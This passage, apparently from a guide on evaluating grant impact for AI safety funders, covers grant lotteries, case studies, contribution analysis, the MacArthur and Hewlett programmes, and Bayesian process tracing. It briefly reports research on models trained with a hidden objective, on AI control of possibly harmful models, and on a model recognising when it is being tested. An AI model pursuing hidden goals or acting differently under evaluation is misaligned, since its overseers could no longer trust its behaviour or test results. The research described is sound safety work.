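Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so an evaluator who looked only for the intended use would have missed them. In AI safety, an unintended use can also be harmful, so an evaluator should record a method's other uses, including in work that makes models more powerful. Patents are a poor measure for this field because safety researchers mostly publish their methods and code openly. The nearest equivalent is to trace a grant to a paper or software, and from there to a company's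 testing procedure.

### Choosing some grants by lot

Most of the fourteen programmes in the replication had no strict cutoff score, which made it difficult to compare near-misses cleanly. As with fellowships, funders can solve this by rejecting the weak proposals and drawing lots among those of similar quality. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this for exploratory grants since 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried it from 2017, and the British Academy began using it for small grants in 2022.

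Funders that use lotteries have mostly reported on cost, fairness and who applies. The British Academy, for example, gave more awards to researchers from ethnic minorities after introducing its lottery, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the lottery was the reason. There is much less evidence on whether the winners' research turned out better than the losers'. The UK Metascience Unit, which the government set up in 2024 to run experiments on how it funds research, has also tried distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Such trials can show whether a funder makes decisions faster, which would help AI safety funders who are short of staff, but it takes far longer to find out whether those decisions are better.

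A lottery can't measure rare successes either. Suppose AI companies adopt a method from 2% of funded projects and from 1% of similar unfunded ones. An evaluator would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, far more than Coefficient's 232 AI safety grants from 2025. A lottery is more useful for common outcomes, such as whether the team carried out the project. If 70% of the losing applicants did so with other money, the funder could learn a lot about displacement from a small sample.

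### Following research out of the university

When a comparison group is impossible, science funders usually turn to case studies. The Payback Framework, which Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney developed at Brunel University in the 1990s, gives case studies of health research a common structure. It sorts benefits into five groups: new knowledge, better future research (including trained people), better-informed policies and products, health gains, and wider economic gains. Evaluators use documents and interviews to trace a project from the choice of question to the use of its results. An AI safety funder could keep most of this framework and replace health gains with lower risk. Contribution analysis is a stricter test of whether each step led to the next.

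The UK uses case studies on a much larger scale. In 2014 its universities submitted 6,975 accounts of how their research had changed something outside academia. Each account had to name the underlying research and give evidence of the change, such as a government document or a letter from a company. Panels of academics and research users scored the accounts, and the scores helped determine each university's public funding. Impact counted for 20% of the overall result, and later for 25%.

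Critics object that universities pick their successes. Suppose two universities each have 100 projects, and 50 changed something at one but only 5 did at the other. If each must submit five accounts, both can submit five excellent ones. The accounts show that research can have such effects and how they came about, but not how often they occur or what the average project achieved.

A funder can correct for this by also studying a random sample of the other projects. Suppose 8 of 100 grants look like successes. The evaluator studies all 8, plus 15 chosen at random from the remaining 92. If 3 of those 15 had a use that nobody had noticed, the best estimate is that about 18 of the 92 did. The true number could be far from 18 because the sample is so small, but the funder would know that its list of successes was incomplete.

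The usual estimate is that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. In 2011, Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 studies of this delay and found that different studies measured it between different events, so the agreement on 17 years means less than it seems to.

An average of how long AI safety ideas have taken to reach practice will be too short, because it leaves out those still on their way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about five years, from the key paper in 2017 to late 2022, when ChatGPT put the method in front of the public. But most technical work on AI safety began after 2014, so no idea from that work can yet have taken 17 years. The ideas that haven't reached practice are either still on their way or have failed, and nobody can tell which.

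### Where AI safety's research directions came from

A timeline compiled in 2026 from 323 documented events shows how differently research directions can develop. By its count, researchers posted 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Yet the last event listed under the older name, reward modelling, dates from 2017, because the work had become an ordinary part of building chatbots. An evaluator who searched only for work labelled as AI safety would think this line of research had ended. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, did shrink, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that had worked on it longest, turned to communications and policy in 2024.

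The timeline lists only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and calculates that researchers published 37 times as much on the subject as would be expected from that amount. This isn't good evidence that interpretability grants are unusually productive, because companies did much of the research at their own expense and the timeline doesn't count that spending. Some large grants also went to mixed programmes that couldn't be assigned to any one subject.

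Interpretability seems to have grown about as fast as AI safety as a whole, so its growth may not need a special explanation. The number of interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, or about 9.5-fold, while the number of AI safety papers rose from 351 to 3,813, or about 10.9-fold. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different keywords.

People disagree about whether interpretability research would have grown without the AI safety movement. In a discussion among effective altruists, a sceptic argued that AI companies would have paid for it anyway, because their customers don't want a product that nobody understands. Someone replied by citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which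 could only send the model questions, failed. The sceptic objected that having the training data made the task too easy. The experiment is evidence about whether interpretability works, but it doesn't show who caused the field to grow.

Differences between companies are more relevant. If customer demand were the main cause, companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of this research. In a quick count of citations in the same discussion, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, with other companies far behind. The count is crude, but it suggests that particular people mattered. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work and published the influential series *Circuits* in 2020, became a co-founder of Anthropic. This supports the view that people worried about AI risk influenced the field, but it is weak evidence that grants did, because Olah did most of this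 work as an employee of AI companies. Grants more plausibly helped people outside the companies enter the subject.

An evaluator would do better to ask how much sooner interpretability grew. Suppose grants and volunteers brought the field's growth forward by one year. The timeline counts 1,223 interpretability papers from 2020 to 2025. If growth had come a year later, the total would have been about 566 plus the number of papers posted in 2019. The movement could therefore claim up to 657 papers, more than half of the total, even though all of them would have appeared a year later anyway. In a field growing this fast, an evaluator should report the time gained, because the number of papers exaggerates the effect of a short delay.

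The case for grants is stronger in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. Redwood Research developed the approach, and the timeline records $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood between 2021 and 2023, plus $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund, a funder that collapsed in 2022. Redwood did most of the early work and relied largely on grants, so there are few steps between the money and the idea. But Redwood had spent much of its first two years on other methods. An evaluator who checked it against its original plans in 2022 might have recommended ending the support before the most valuable work began. The Howard Hughes approach is meant to reduce that risk.

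### Showing that a grant led to adoption

To claim that a company or regulator uses a method because of a grant, a funder needs evidence that the grant made the research possible and that the user would not soon have had an equivalent method anyway. The table lists the evidence to collect.

| What to establish | Where to look | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| When the work began | Dated drafts, code history, the grant application | The team had nearly finished before the money arrived |
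| What the money paid for | Payroll and computing bills | Another funder would have covered the same costs |
| Who else was close | Other teams' papers and code, and interviews with them | A rival had an equivalent method within months |
| How the user found the method | Design documents, public consultations, the engineer or official who chose it | They had already started building their own |
| Whether they use it | Published safety tests, software that depends on the grantee's code, outside auditors | It appears only in a list of related work |
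| Whether its use changed anything | Records of a delayed release, a retrained model or a stricter rule | They would have made the same decision without it |

Companies sometimes publish evidence that they have used a research method. In May 2026 Anthropic described a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When it used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This is much stronger evidence than a citation because it shows how the company used the method and what it learned. It doesn't show whether the finding changed the decision to release the model. Since Anthropic developed the method itself, an outside funder could claim credit for it only by showing that earlier grant-funded work had contributed.

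Most of the other evidence is easy to lose, because engineers change jobs and a company may refuse to share internal documents years later. A funder can ask grantees from the start to keep dated drafts and note the name of anyone at a company or regulator who asks about the work. An evaluator should then interview those people within a few months of adoption, in confidence if necessary, and ask what they would have used instead.

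The answers allow a rough estimate of the time gained. Suppose a grantee releases a testing method in March 2027 and a company adopts it in September. Another team, working without the grant, releases an equivalent method in January 2028. If the company had taken the same six months to adopt the second method, it would have been using it by July 2028, so the grant gave the company ten extra months of better testing. If the company's engineers say they would have built their own version by December 2027, the gain falls to three months.

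## Testing how a grant worked with contribution analysis

Contribution analysis tests each link of a theory of change and looks for rival explanations for the results. It is meant for programmes such as one that spends five years training people and supporting research groups. Such a programme produces no single item, like a testing method, that an evaluator could date and trace to its adopters, and it often has no rejected applicants to compare with.

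### What the method claims

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who had worked with the federal auditor-general, introduced contribution analysis in 1999 and set it out in a journal article in 2001. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) traces how it changed across 53 publications. At first Mayne only wanted to help officials make better use of performance figures they already collected. He later proposed it as a way to evaluate complex programmes when a controlled comparison was impractical or impossible.

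By 2011 Mayne had settled on five conditions for reasonably calling a programme a contributory cause of an outcome. The theory of change must be plausible, the programme must have carried out its activities as planned, and evidence must confirm the main links in that theory. The evaluator must also have accounted for other influences and ruled out alternative explanations. Meeting all five conditions supports the claim but does not prove it.

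### The steps, with an invented programme

In an invented example, a funder spends $40 million from 2027 to 2031 to build a field of AI auditing, in which outsiders check whether a company's model is as safe as the company says. In 2026, one of the ten largest AI developers pays for an outside audit before each major release, and by the end of 2031, six do.

In Mayne's first step, the evaluator sets a question that evidence could answer, such as whether the programme helped to bring about audits at the five companies that started paying for them after 2026. "Did our money work?" is too vague. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, an online guide to the method, also recommends deciding how confident the answer has to be and checking whether an important contribution is plausible at all. If the programme had trained five people for a profession of 5,000, the evaluator could stop there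 because an important contribution would be implausible.

In the second step, the evaluator sets out the theory of change, with the assumption behind each link, and lists the rival explanations. This case has three serious rivals. A law requiring outside audits took effect in January 2030. An accident in 2028 had already led business customers to ask for audits. Large accounting firms were also training their own AI auditors and might have supplied enough without the programme. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, also list rivals in this step. This is sensible, because an evaluator who thinks of them only at the end will have spent most of the budget investigating the favoured explanation.

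The third step is to summarize the existing evidence. Two French evaluators, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, suggested setting it out in a table, link by link.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence already available | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants pay for training and research | Universities can find people to teach auditing | 150 people have completed a course | Strong |
| Graduates become auditors | Audit firms have money to hire | 90 of them are auditors, out of about 200 worldwide | Strong |
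| Auditors agree on a sound method | Competing groups will accept a common standard | Four of six outside experts rate a grantee's standard as sound | Medium |
| Companies pay for audits | Companies trust auditors with access to their models | Five more companies do, and grantees say they persuaded them | Weak |
| Companies fix the problems found | Managers will accept delays | Company reports describe 14 fixes | Medium |

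In the fourth step, the evaluator uses this to write a first contribution story and marks its weak points. In this story, the programme trained auditors, the auditors wrote a good standard, and companies paid for audits because of the standard. The fourth link is the weakest because it relies on the grantees' word. The story also doesn't explain why three of the five companies started within months of the new law.

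The fifth step is to collect more evidence. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, recommends concentrating on the links that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would be most likely to challenge, which he and a colleague call "causal hotspots". Here the evaluator interviews the manager who approved the first audit at each of the five companies and asks for dated documents. The evaluator finds these managers through the audit contracts, not through the grantees.

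Two companies started in 2029, before the law, because customers insisted. Both used the grantee's standard. They had approached accounting firms first, but those firms had nobody who could test a model. Their managers think they would otherwise have started a year later. Two more started in 2030 because of the law and hired audit firms staffed mostly by the programme's graduates. They say that without those firms they would have waited about six months for an auditor. The fifth also started because of the law, but hired an accounting firm that had trained its own staff.

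In the last step the evaluator revises the story, and goes back to the fourth step if it is still weak. The final claim might read:

> The programme was a contributory cause of outside audits at four of the five companies. Two of them sought an audit because of their customers and two because of the law. The programme supplied auditors and a standard that let them start roughly 6 to 12 months sooner. The programme played no visible part at the fifth company. Companies fixed problems that the auditors found, but they might have found the same problems themselves.

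In this account, unlike the first, the programme made audits possible sooner for companies that had other reasons to want one. It did not persuade any company to want an audit. The claim still depends on managers remembering correctly what they would have done, so the evaluator should report the 6 to 12 months as an estimate from four interviews.

### Causes that work only together

Mayne later described causes as packages. At the two companies that started audits in 2029, the package consisted of pressure from customers, trained auditors, an accepted standard and a company willing to give access to its model. Together these were enough to start the audits, which would not have started then if any one of them had been missing. But a different package could produce an audit too. At the fifth company, it consisted of the law and an accounting firm.

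Mayne took this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called such a cause an INUS condition. The auditors are an Insufficient but Necessary part of their package, which is itself Unnecessary, since other packages exist, but Sufficient. A funder who wants to repeat the programme in another country should check that the rest of the package exists there. If that country has no audit law and customers don't care, the money may train 150 auditors who have nobody to audit.

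To judge whether a grant was a necessary part of a causal package, an evaluator has to ask what would have happened without the grant. This makes it hard to maintain Mayne's claim that contribution analysis does not rest on a counterfactual argument. Evaluators who avoid the question cannot distinguish a grant that helped from one that was merely there at the time. They can ask it informally, as in the interviews above, without a comparison group.

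### How evaluators have used it

Contribution analysis is now well established. The UK government's evaluation guidance, *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), lists it among the theory-based methods for judging impact. But evaluators seldom carry it out in full. *Tools and tips for implementing contribution analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws lessons from five advocacy evaluations by Itad, a British consultancy. Each took 6 to 18 months and had a team of fewer than ten. None completed all the steps in order, and no one raised a hand when the team asked an audience at the UK Evaluation Society's 2019 conference whether they had ever done so.

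A show of hands at one conference is weak evidence about the whole profession, but Hopkins's reasons would apply almost anywhere. Funders ask questions that are too broad, such as what influence all their work has had. Busy staff have little time to help with a theory of change. Key witnesses can be impossible to reach. In Germany the team wanted to check its findings with a member of parliament, but the parties were negotiating a coalition throughout data collection, so the team had to soften some conclusions. By the time evaluators should be testing alternative explanations, everyone is tired and the first draft of the story has begun to look convincing. Hopkins is often more comfortable saying that Itad's work "draws on" contribution analysis.

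Delahais and Toulemonde similarly concluded, after five years of practice, that they could not promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously in one evaluation. Delahais adds in *Contribution analysis* that some people now use the term as a flattering label for any evaluation based on a theory of change. A funder who buys a contribution analysis should therefore ask which rival explanations the evaluator will test, and how.

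Contribution analysis can handle research whose influence is spread across many organisations, if evaluators put in enough effort. Delahais and Toulemonde used it to find out whether two forestry research centres had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. They set out five ways research might have had an effect and included the work of international charities as another cause. They then interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. The centres' most important contributions were to national management standards and to the criteria that timber companies must meet for certification. Outside reviewers examined the main findings and questioned the doubtful ones.

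That result would be useful to an AI safety funder because it shows where research had its effect. If the same were true of AI, a grantee who helped write technical standards might achieve more than one who published more papers. Another of Delahais's examples, simplified for teaching, is a foundation that supports life sciences research. The evaluators found eight ways its support had helped. One was that long-term backing made a project credible enough to attract other money. They also found that the foundation made more difference to research teams than to institutions, a finding it could act on.

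### MacArthur's nuclear programme

Between 2014 and 2020 the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to reduce nuclear risk. The grants paid for policy research, talks between experts and officials, and training. The foundation hoped they would help stabilise the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, and lead by 2030 to a global agreement to stop producing weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and to eliminate existing stockpiles. In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) tested this theory of change link by link, much as a contribution analyst would.

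The evidence supported the early links in the causal chain. Grantees had produced credible proposals, officials had read them, and some governments had acted. For example, in 2016 Congress began spending $5 million a year on research into running naval reactors on low-enriched uranium, which is less likely to end up in weapons. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had influenced this decision. But Gienapp and colleagues found little evidence that such successes were making the treaty system more stable, and saw no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 or 2030 goals.

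One of the successes shows how easily an evaluation can miss a rival explanation. Grantees had campaigned for years against an unfinished plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. The government closed the project in 2018, and officials agreed that outside experts had shaped the debate. But by then the projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which might have ended the project by itself. Gienapp and colleagues discuss the cost mainly as one of the grantees' arguments. For a fuller test, evaluators would also treat the cost as a rival cause and ask the decision-makers whether they had needed the grantees to point it out.

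The choice of interviewees favoured the grantees. Of the 146 interviews, 87 were with grantees and 14 with fellows on a MacArthur-funded scheme, so 69% were with people who had benefited from MacArthur's money. Another 21 were with officials, most of whom grantees had suggested. The MacArthur Foundation acknowledges in its account of the methods that grantees might overstate their influence to keep their funding. The positive findings are therefore less certain, but the negative ones are more convincing because even people with a reason to exaggerate could not show progress towards the long-term goals.

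MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear work. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explained that they "did not see a line of sight" to the goals in the time available, which is almost the evaluation's own wording. But the foundation describes the evaluation as one of several inputs to the decision. A new president had also recently taken over, and the lead officer for nuclear grants had left. The evaluation was probably a contributory cause of the exit, in Mayne's sense.

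It is less clear that the evidence justified leaving. The evaluation tested whether MacArthur would reach two very ambitious goals by fixed dates, not whether the grants did enough good for their cost. The treaty system was much weaker in 2020 than when the programme began, but it might have been weaker still without the grants. Gienapp and colleagues call much of the progress "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline. A funder whose stated aim had been to slow the decline could have read the same findings as a reason to stay. MacArthur warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be a misuse.

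MacArthur had been the largest foundation remaining in the field. It spent about $30 million more before it left, including $12.8 million for ten core organisations. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly half of those ten had found some replacement money by the end, but most worried that they could not continue as before. AI safety also depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient. If an evaluation tested the wrong goal and led Coefficient to abandon a whole area, it could do similar damage.

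### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

The Hewlett Foundation, another American philanthropy, came to a more positive conclusion about its attempt to build a field. From 2014 to 2023 it spent $163.6 million on cyber policy, which includes computer security, encryption and privacy. It wanted to produce experts who understood both technology and policy. It began with $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and later supported think tanks and training for journalists. Hewlett's program is probably the closest precedent for what AI safety funders are trying to do.

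Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) found that the field had become larger and better connected, with more graduates and more accurate reporting. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" most grantees' view that Hewlett had a significant effect. Nearly all the people interviewed for the evaluation had worked on the initiative as foundation staff or consultants, received money from it or funded the same field.

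The obvious rival explanation is that cyber policy would have grown anyway, as governments and companies took hacking more seriously. One expert who praised Hewlett also described the field's growth as inevitable. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett Foundation staff write that their grants both created interest in the field and benefited from interest that was already growing. They call the initiative "indispensable" but admit that this is harder to prove.

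The evaluation's summary reports no test that would distinguish between the two explanations. Universities without Hewlett grants also set up cyber programmes. They may have copied the ones Hewlett paid for or responded to the same demand from students and employers. An evaluator could have asked the founders of these programmes what prompted them and when they started planning. If most had started before the Hewlett-funded programmes produced their first graduates, or had never looked at the three funded universities, the case for Hewlett's influence would be much weaker.

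Hewlett may also have displaced money from other funders. Some interviewees thought its large early grants had made other funders feel unnecessary, and that more would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners. If so, some of the growth Hewlett paid for might have happened with other funders' money. The evaluators raised this as a lesson for future programmes, but it also affects how much credit Hewlett can claim.

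### Can it reject the story it started with?

Because the analysis starts from the funder's own theory, an evaluator may find support for each link and never notice a better explanation. Hopkins considers this confirmation bias a particular danger when the team is testing its first draft. MacArthur's case shows that it is avoidable, since the evaluators there rejected an important part of the funder's theory. Dated goals helped them, because it is much easier to tell whether "a stable treaty system by 2025" has been missed than whether "a stronger field" has.

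One remedy is to start with the outcome and work backwards. Hopkins suggests asking what happened, what might have contributed to it, what led to those factors, and only then what the funder did. In the auditing example, an evaluator who started with the companies' contracts would have learned about the law and the customers before the programme. Delahais agrees that this reduces the risk of overestimating a contribution, but doesn't think it eliminates that risk.

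The choice of interviewees probably matters just as much. Suppose 40 officials have dealt with a group of grantees and 10 of them think the grantees made a difference. If the grantees suggest ten officials to interview and eight of them hold that view, 80% of the interviewees will credit the grantees, compared with 25% of all the officials. Interviewing more people from the same list won't help. An evaluator can draw up a second list from meeting records or public documents and report the two groups' answers separately.

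Hopkins also recommends that one team member act as "bias detector" in each workshop and challenge colleagues' claims. This takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying, but Hopkins reports no evidence that it changes an evaluation's conclusions. An outside reviewer with access to the notes and documents, as in the forestry study, seems a stronger check.

### The missing size of the effect

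Contribution analysis can support the claim that a programme helped, but it can't show how much. BetterEvaluation lists that question among those the method is unsuitable for. This is a serious limitation for a funder choosing between auditing and fellowships, since both may have helped and one may have helped ten times as much per dollar.

Ton thinks funders too often ask how large an effect was. He would replace the term "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" in most contracts, because understanding how a change happened does more to improve the next programme. His example is a Dutch programme for advocacy groups, whose reports were full of counts of laws changed and papers published. An official who evaluated the programme would have preferred to learn how the groups had adapted their tactics. Ton teaches a course on contribution analysis, so he is not neutral, but the official's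 complaint is fair. It applies best to a funder who has already decided to continue funding and wants to do better.

Mayne recognised that funders would keep asking how much a grant contributed. In 2019 he, Ton and others explored ways to score the relative importance of different causes. Scores can help when the effects of the causes add up, as when two campaigns each win over some voters. They are much less informative when every part of a package is necessary, because a share of the credit, such as a Shapley value, doesn't show what would happen without that part.

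Estimating the time gained is more useful than calling the programme a "contributory cause". In the auditing example, two companies started audits 12 months sooner and two started 6 months sooner, for a total of 36 months, or three extra company-years of audits. The programme cost $40 million, or about $13 million per extra company-year. This figure relies on the managers' uncertain guesses and leaves out anything the graduates and the standard achieve after 2031, which may be most of the programme's value. Still, the funder can now ask whether a year of outside audits at one large developer is worth $13 million.

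### Giving rival explanations a fair test

Hopkins found that evaluators rarely have the resources to investigate more than a handful of alternative explanations in depth. If a causal chain has five links with three alternative explanations each, and testing each explanation takes five interviews, the evaluator needs 75 interviews. Testing only the three explanations at the weakest link takes 15.

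Evaluators can therefore do better by examining a few outcomes closely than by spreading the same effort across many. Hewlett commissioned an evaluation of a network that campaigned for changes to US foreign aid. According to RK Evaluation & Strategies, one of the firms involved, the evaluators examined four federal policy outcomes in depth and assessed the network's other results more broadly. An AI safety funder could likewise select two or three outcomes for close study, without leaving the choice to the grantee. Before any interviews begin, it could also set aside part of the budget for testing rival explanations.

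In 2012, Lemire, Nielsen and a colleague proposed a more formal aid, the Relevant Explanation Finder, which evaluators use to work through the rival explanations and other influences one by one. A team that tried it on a health programme in primary schools found it useful but wanted simpler criteria. Evaluators can also decide in advance what evidence would count against each explanation. Mayne and Barbara Befani went further by combining contribution analysis with process tracing. Delahais warns that such tests become confusing when there are too many of them, or when no likely result would change anyone's mind.

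Evaluators still have no agreed standards for a good contribution analysis. Nielsen and Lemire propose a tentative set, which would require evaluators to explain why they chose certain links to test and to examine the main alternative explanations openly. These standards would make weak work easier to spot, but they wouldn't show that careful work gets the right answer. Most of the case studies they summarise conclude that the method was useful, but that conclusion usually came from the people who had applied it. Their summary includes no study that compared the method's findings with the results of a randomised trial.

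AI safety funders could run a small test of this kind. A fellowship with enough applicants could commission a near-miss study of its effect on careers, and separately ask a contribution analyst who hasn't seen the results to judge from documents and interviews roughly how much difference the fellowship made, if any. One such pair would prove little, but after ten, funders would have some idea of whether the analysts credit programmes that changed nothing, and how far to trust them on the many grants without a comparison group.

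## Weighing evidence about one outcome with process tracing

Contribution analysis covers a whole theory of change, whereas process tracing suits a funder who wants to know whether a grant helped to produce one particular outcome, such as a clause in a law. For each possible explanation of the outcome, the evaluator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true and if it were false.

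### Origin and steps

Political scientists have used process tracing for decades to explain events that happened only once, such as the outbreak of the First World War. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, contrasts it with statistical studies, which may show that a type of programme works on average but don't explain what happened in any one place. Process tracing explains the single case, but the explanation may not hold elsewhere. Aid evaluators adopted the method in the early 2010s. Barbara Befani, writing for the Swedish aid expert group EBA (2021), credits Claire Hutchings at the anti-poverty charity Oxfam with its first use in development evaluation.

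In an invented example, a foundation pays a policy group to write a memo for a parliamentary committee that is drafting an AI law. The memo proposes that AI developers report serious accidents to the government within 72 hours. A year later, parliament passes the law with such a clause.

The evaluator first states the claim and its rivals precisely. "The grant influenced the law" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the drafter took the clause from the memo, either directly or through a colleague. One rival is that the committee's staff wrote the clause without outside help. Another is that the staff and the policy group both copied an older law from another country. The explanations must not overlap and should cover every possibility, or their probabilities will not add up to 100%. This is harder when causes can combine. In Bennett's example, suspect A, suspect B, both or neither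 may have committed a murder, so the detective needs evidence that would distinguish two people working together from one acting alone.

Next, the evaluator lists what each explanation predicts, ideally before collecting anything. Estelle Raimondo, in a chapter of Revillard's *Policy Evaluation*, distinguishes evidence that evaluators need to find, because an explanation looks doubtful without it, from evidence they would love to find, because it would greatly strengthen the explanation. The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) adds a useful checklist of four kinds of evidence. For the memo, they would be:

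- an account, such as an interview with the drafter
- a trace, such as a copy of the memo in the committee's files
- a sequence, such as the dates of the memo and of each draft of the law
- a pattern, such as how often the committee uses wording from outsiders

The third step is to search for evidence, putting as much effort into the rival explanations as into the claim. Bennett warns that researchers often study the programme's theory in depth and the alternatives only briefly. He also advises looking for different kinds of evidence, since a fifth interview with committee staff will probably add less than a first look at the drafts. Evaluators should search for longer when the claim is surprising or when a mistake would have serious consequences. The last step is to weigh the evidence they found.

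Unlike historians, funders can decide in advance what evidence a grantee should keep. But grantees may then produce the evidence without the result. For example, a policy group that knows its funder looks for matching text may propose clauses that the committee has already drafted. Dated copies of the group's proposal and the committee's draft would expose this.

### The four tests

Political scientists sort evidence into four tests by how probable it is if the claim is true and if it is false.

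A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it changes the evaluator's confidence a little. A hoop test looks for evidence that is very likely if the claim is true but also fairly likely if it is false. A claim that fails is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be false. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but many true claims produce no such evidence. Doubly decisive evidence is very likely if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false, so whether the evaluator finds it settles the question.

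The probabilities in the table are invented. The last two columns show how each result would change an evaluator's initial confidence of 30%.

| Test | Example for the memo | Likely if true | Likely if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The policy group met committee staff | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The committee had the memo before the clause first appeared | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
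| Smoking gun | An email from the drafter says to paste in the memo's clause | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | A full editing history shows the text coming from the memo | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

These are points on a continuous scale, and a lot of real evidence falls between them. Weak evidence can also add up. Four independent pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence of the strength shown in the table would together raise the evaluator's confidence from 30% to 68%.

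### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a claim *C* after the evaluator finds evidence *E*:

P(*C* | *E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) / [P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*E* | not *C*)]

Here P(*C*) is the probability before the evidence, P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Dividing the second of these by the third gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The same rule is shorter in odds:

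new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator starts at 30%, because about three in ten earlier memos to this committee had supplied wording for a law. The evaluator then finds that the clause matches the memo almost word for word. This is 60% likely if the drafter used the memo, since drafters often rewrite what they borrow, and 10% likely if not. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the new probability is:

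0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

In an interview, the drafter then says that nobody on the team read the memo. The evaluator thinks this statement is 20% likely even if the claim is true, because the drafter may have forgotten or may not want to admit copying from a campaign group. It is 60% likely if the claim is false. The ratio is one third:

0.72 × 0.20 / (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.60) = 0.144 / 0.312 = 46%

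The clause now seems more likely to have come from the memo than it did at the start, but it is still slightly more likely to have come from somewhere else.

The 10% for matching text is a weighted average over the rival explanations. Suppose the evaluator started with a 50% chance that the staff wrote the clause themselves and a 20% chance that both sides copied a foreign law. A close match would occur 4% of the time in the first case and 25% of the time in the second, so the average is (0.50 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.70 = 10%. Seeing the match lowers the probability of the first rival from 50% to 8% but leaves the second at 20%. The obvious next step is to look for an older law with the same wording. If the evaluator finds none, and such a search would miss a real source one time in ten, confidence in the memo rises from 46% to 71%.

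All of these results depend on the probabilities chosen. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | After the matching text | After the drafter's denial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 46% |
| Start at 10% | 40% | 18% |
| Start at 50% | 86% | 67% |
| Matching text is 30% likely if the claim is false | 46% | 22% |
| Matching text is 2% likely if the claim is false | 93% | 81% |
| Denial is 5% likely if the claim is true | 72% | 18% |
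| Denial is 40% likely if the claim is true | 72% | 63% |

The right estimate depends heavily on the details of the match. 30% may be about right if the shared words are a stock legal phrase, but even 2% may be too high if the law repeats a mistaken cross-reference from the memo.

Evaluators should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a newspaper quotes the drafter's denial and the evaluator treats the article as a second witness, applying the ratio of one third again would lower the probability from 46% to 22%, even though the article adds no new evidence. The same mistake can favour the grantee. If the committee's official summary copies the clause from the law, counting the match in both documents would raise the starting 30% to 94%, instead of 72%. For each new item, the evaluator should ask how likely it was given everything already found. Once the clause is in the law, the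 summary will contain it no matter who wrote the clause, so the summary's likelihood ratio is 1.

### The health-care campaign in Ghana

Several writers on process tracing have used the same real case, a campaign for free health care in Ghana. In March 2011, Ghanaian organisations and Oxfam published a report on the country's health insurance scheme. Oxfam's *Don’t copy Ghana’s health insurance* (2011) says they estimated that fewer than one in five Ghanaians benefited from the scheme, while the National Health Insurance Authority had claimed to cover two-thirds. The authority criticised the report eight days later, and Oxfam (2011) published a reply. The authority later changed how it counted active members.

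*Effectiveness Review* (Stedman-Bryce, 2013), written for Oxfam, used process tracing to evaluate the campaign. The Centre for Development Impact later sorted some of the evidence by type of test. One claim was that the campaign had helped its member organisations work together. Two straws in the wind supported this claim. Members had attended a briefing on the report, and advocacy increased after the report was published. The claim also passed a hoop test, because the members had done little coordinated advocacy for free health care before the report. If they had already been doing a lot, it would be hard to credit the campaign.

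The smoking gun was a statement about the membership figures by Ghana's delegation, which said at a meeting in Geneva that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". The Centre for Development Impact considers this strong evidence because the authority had at first dismissed the report and so was unlikely to credit it without good reason.

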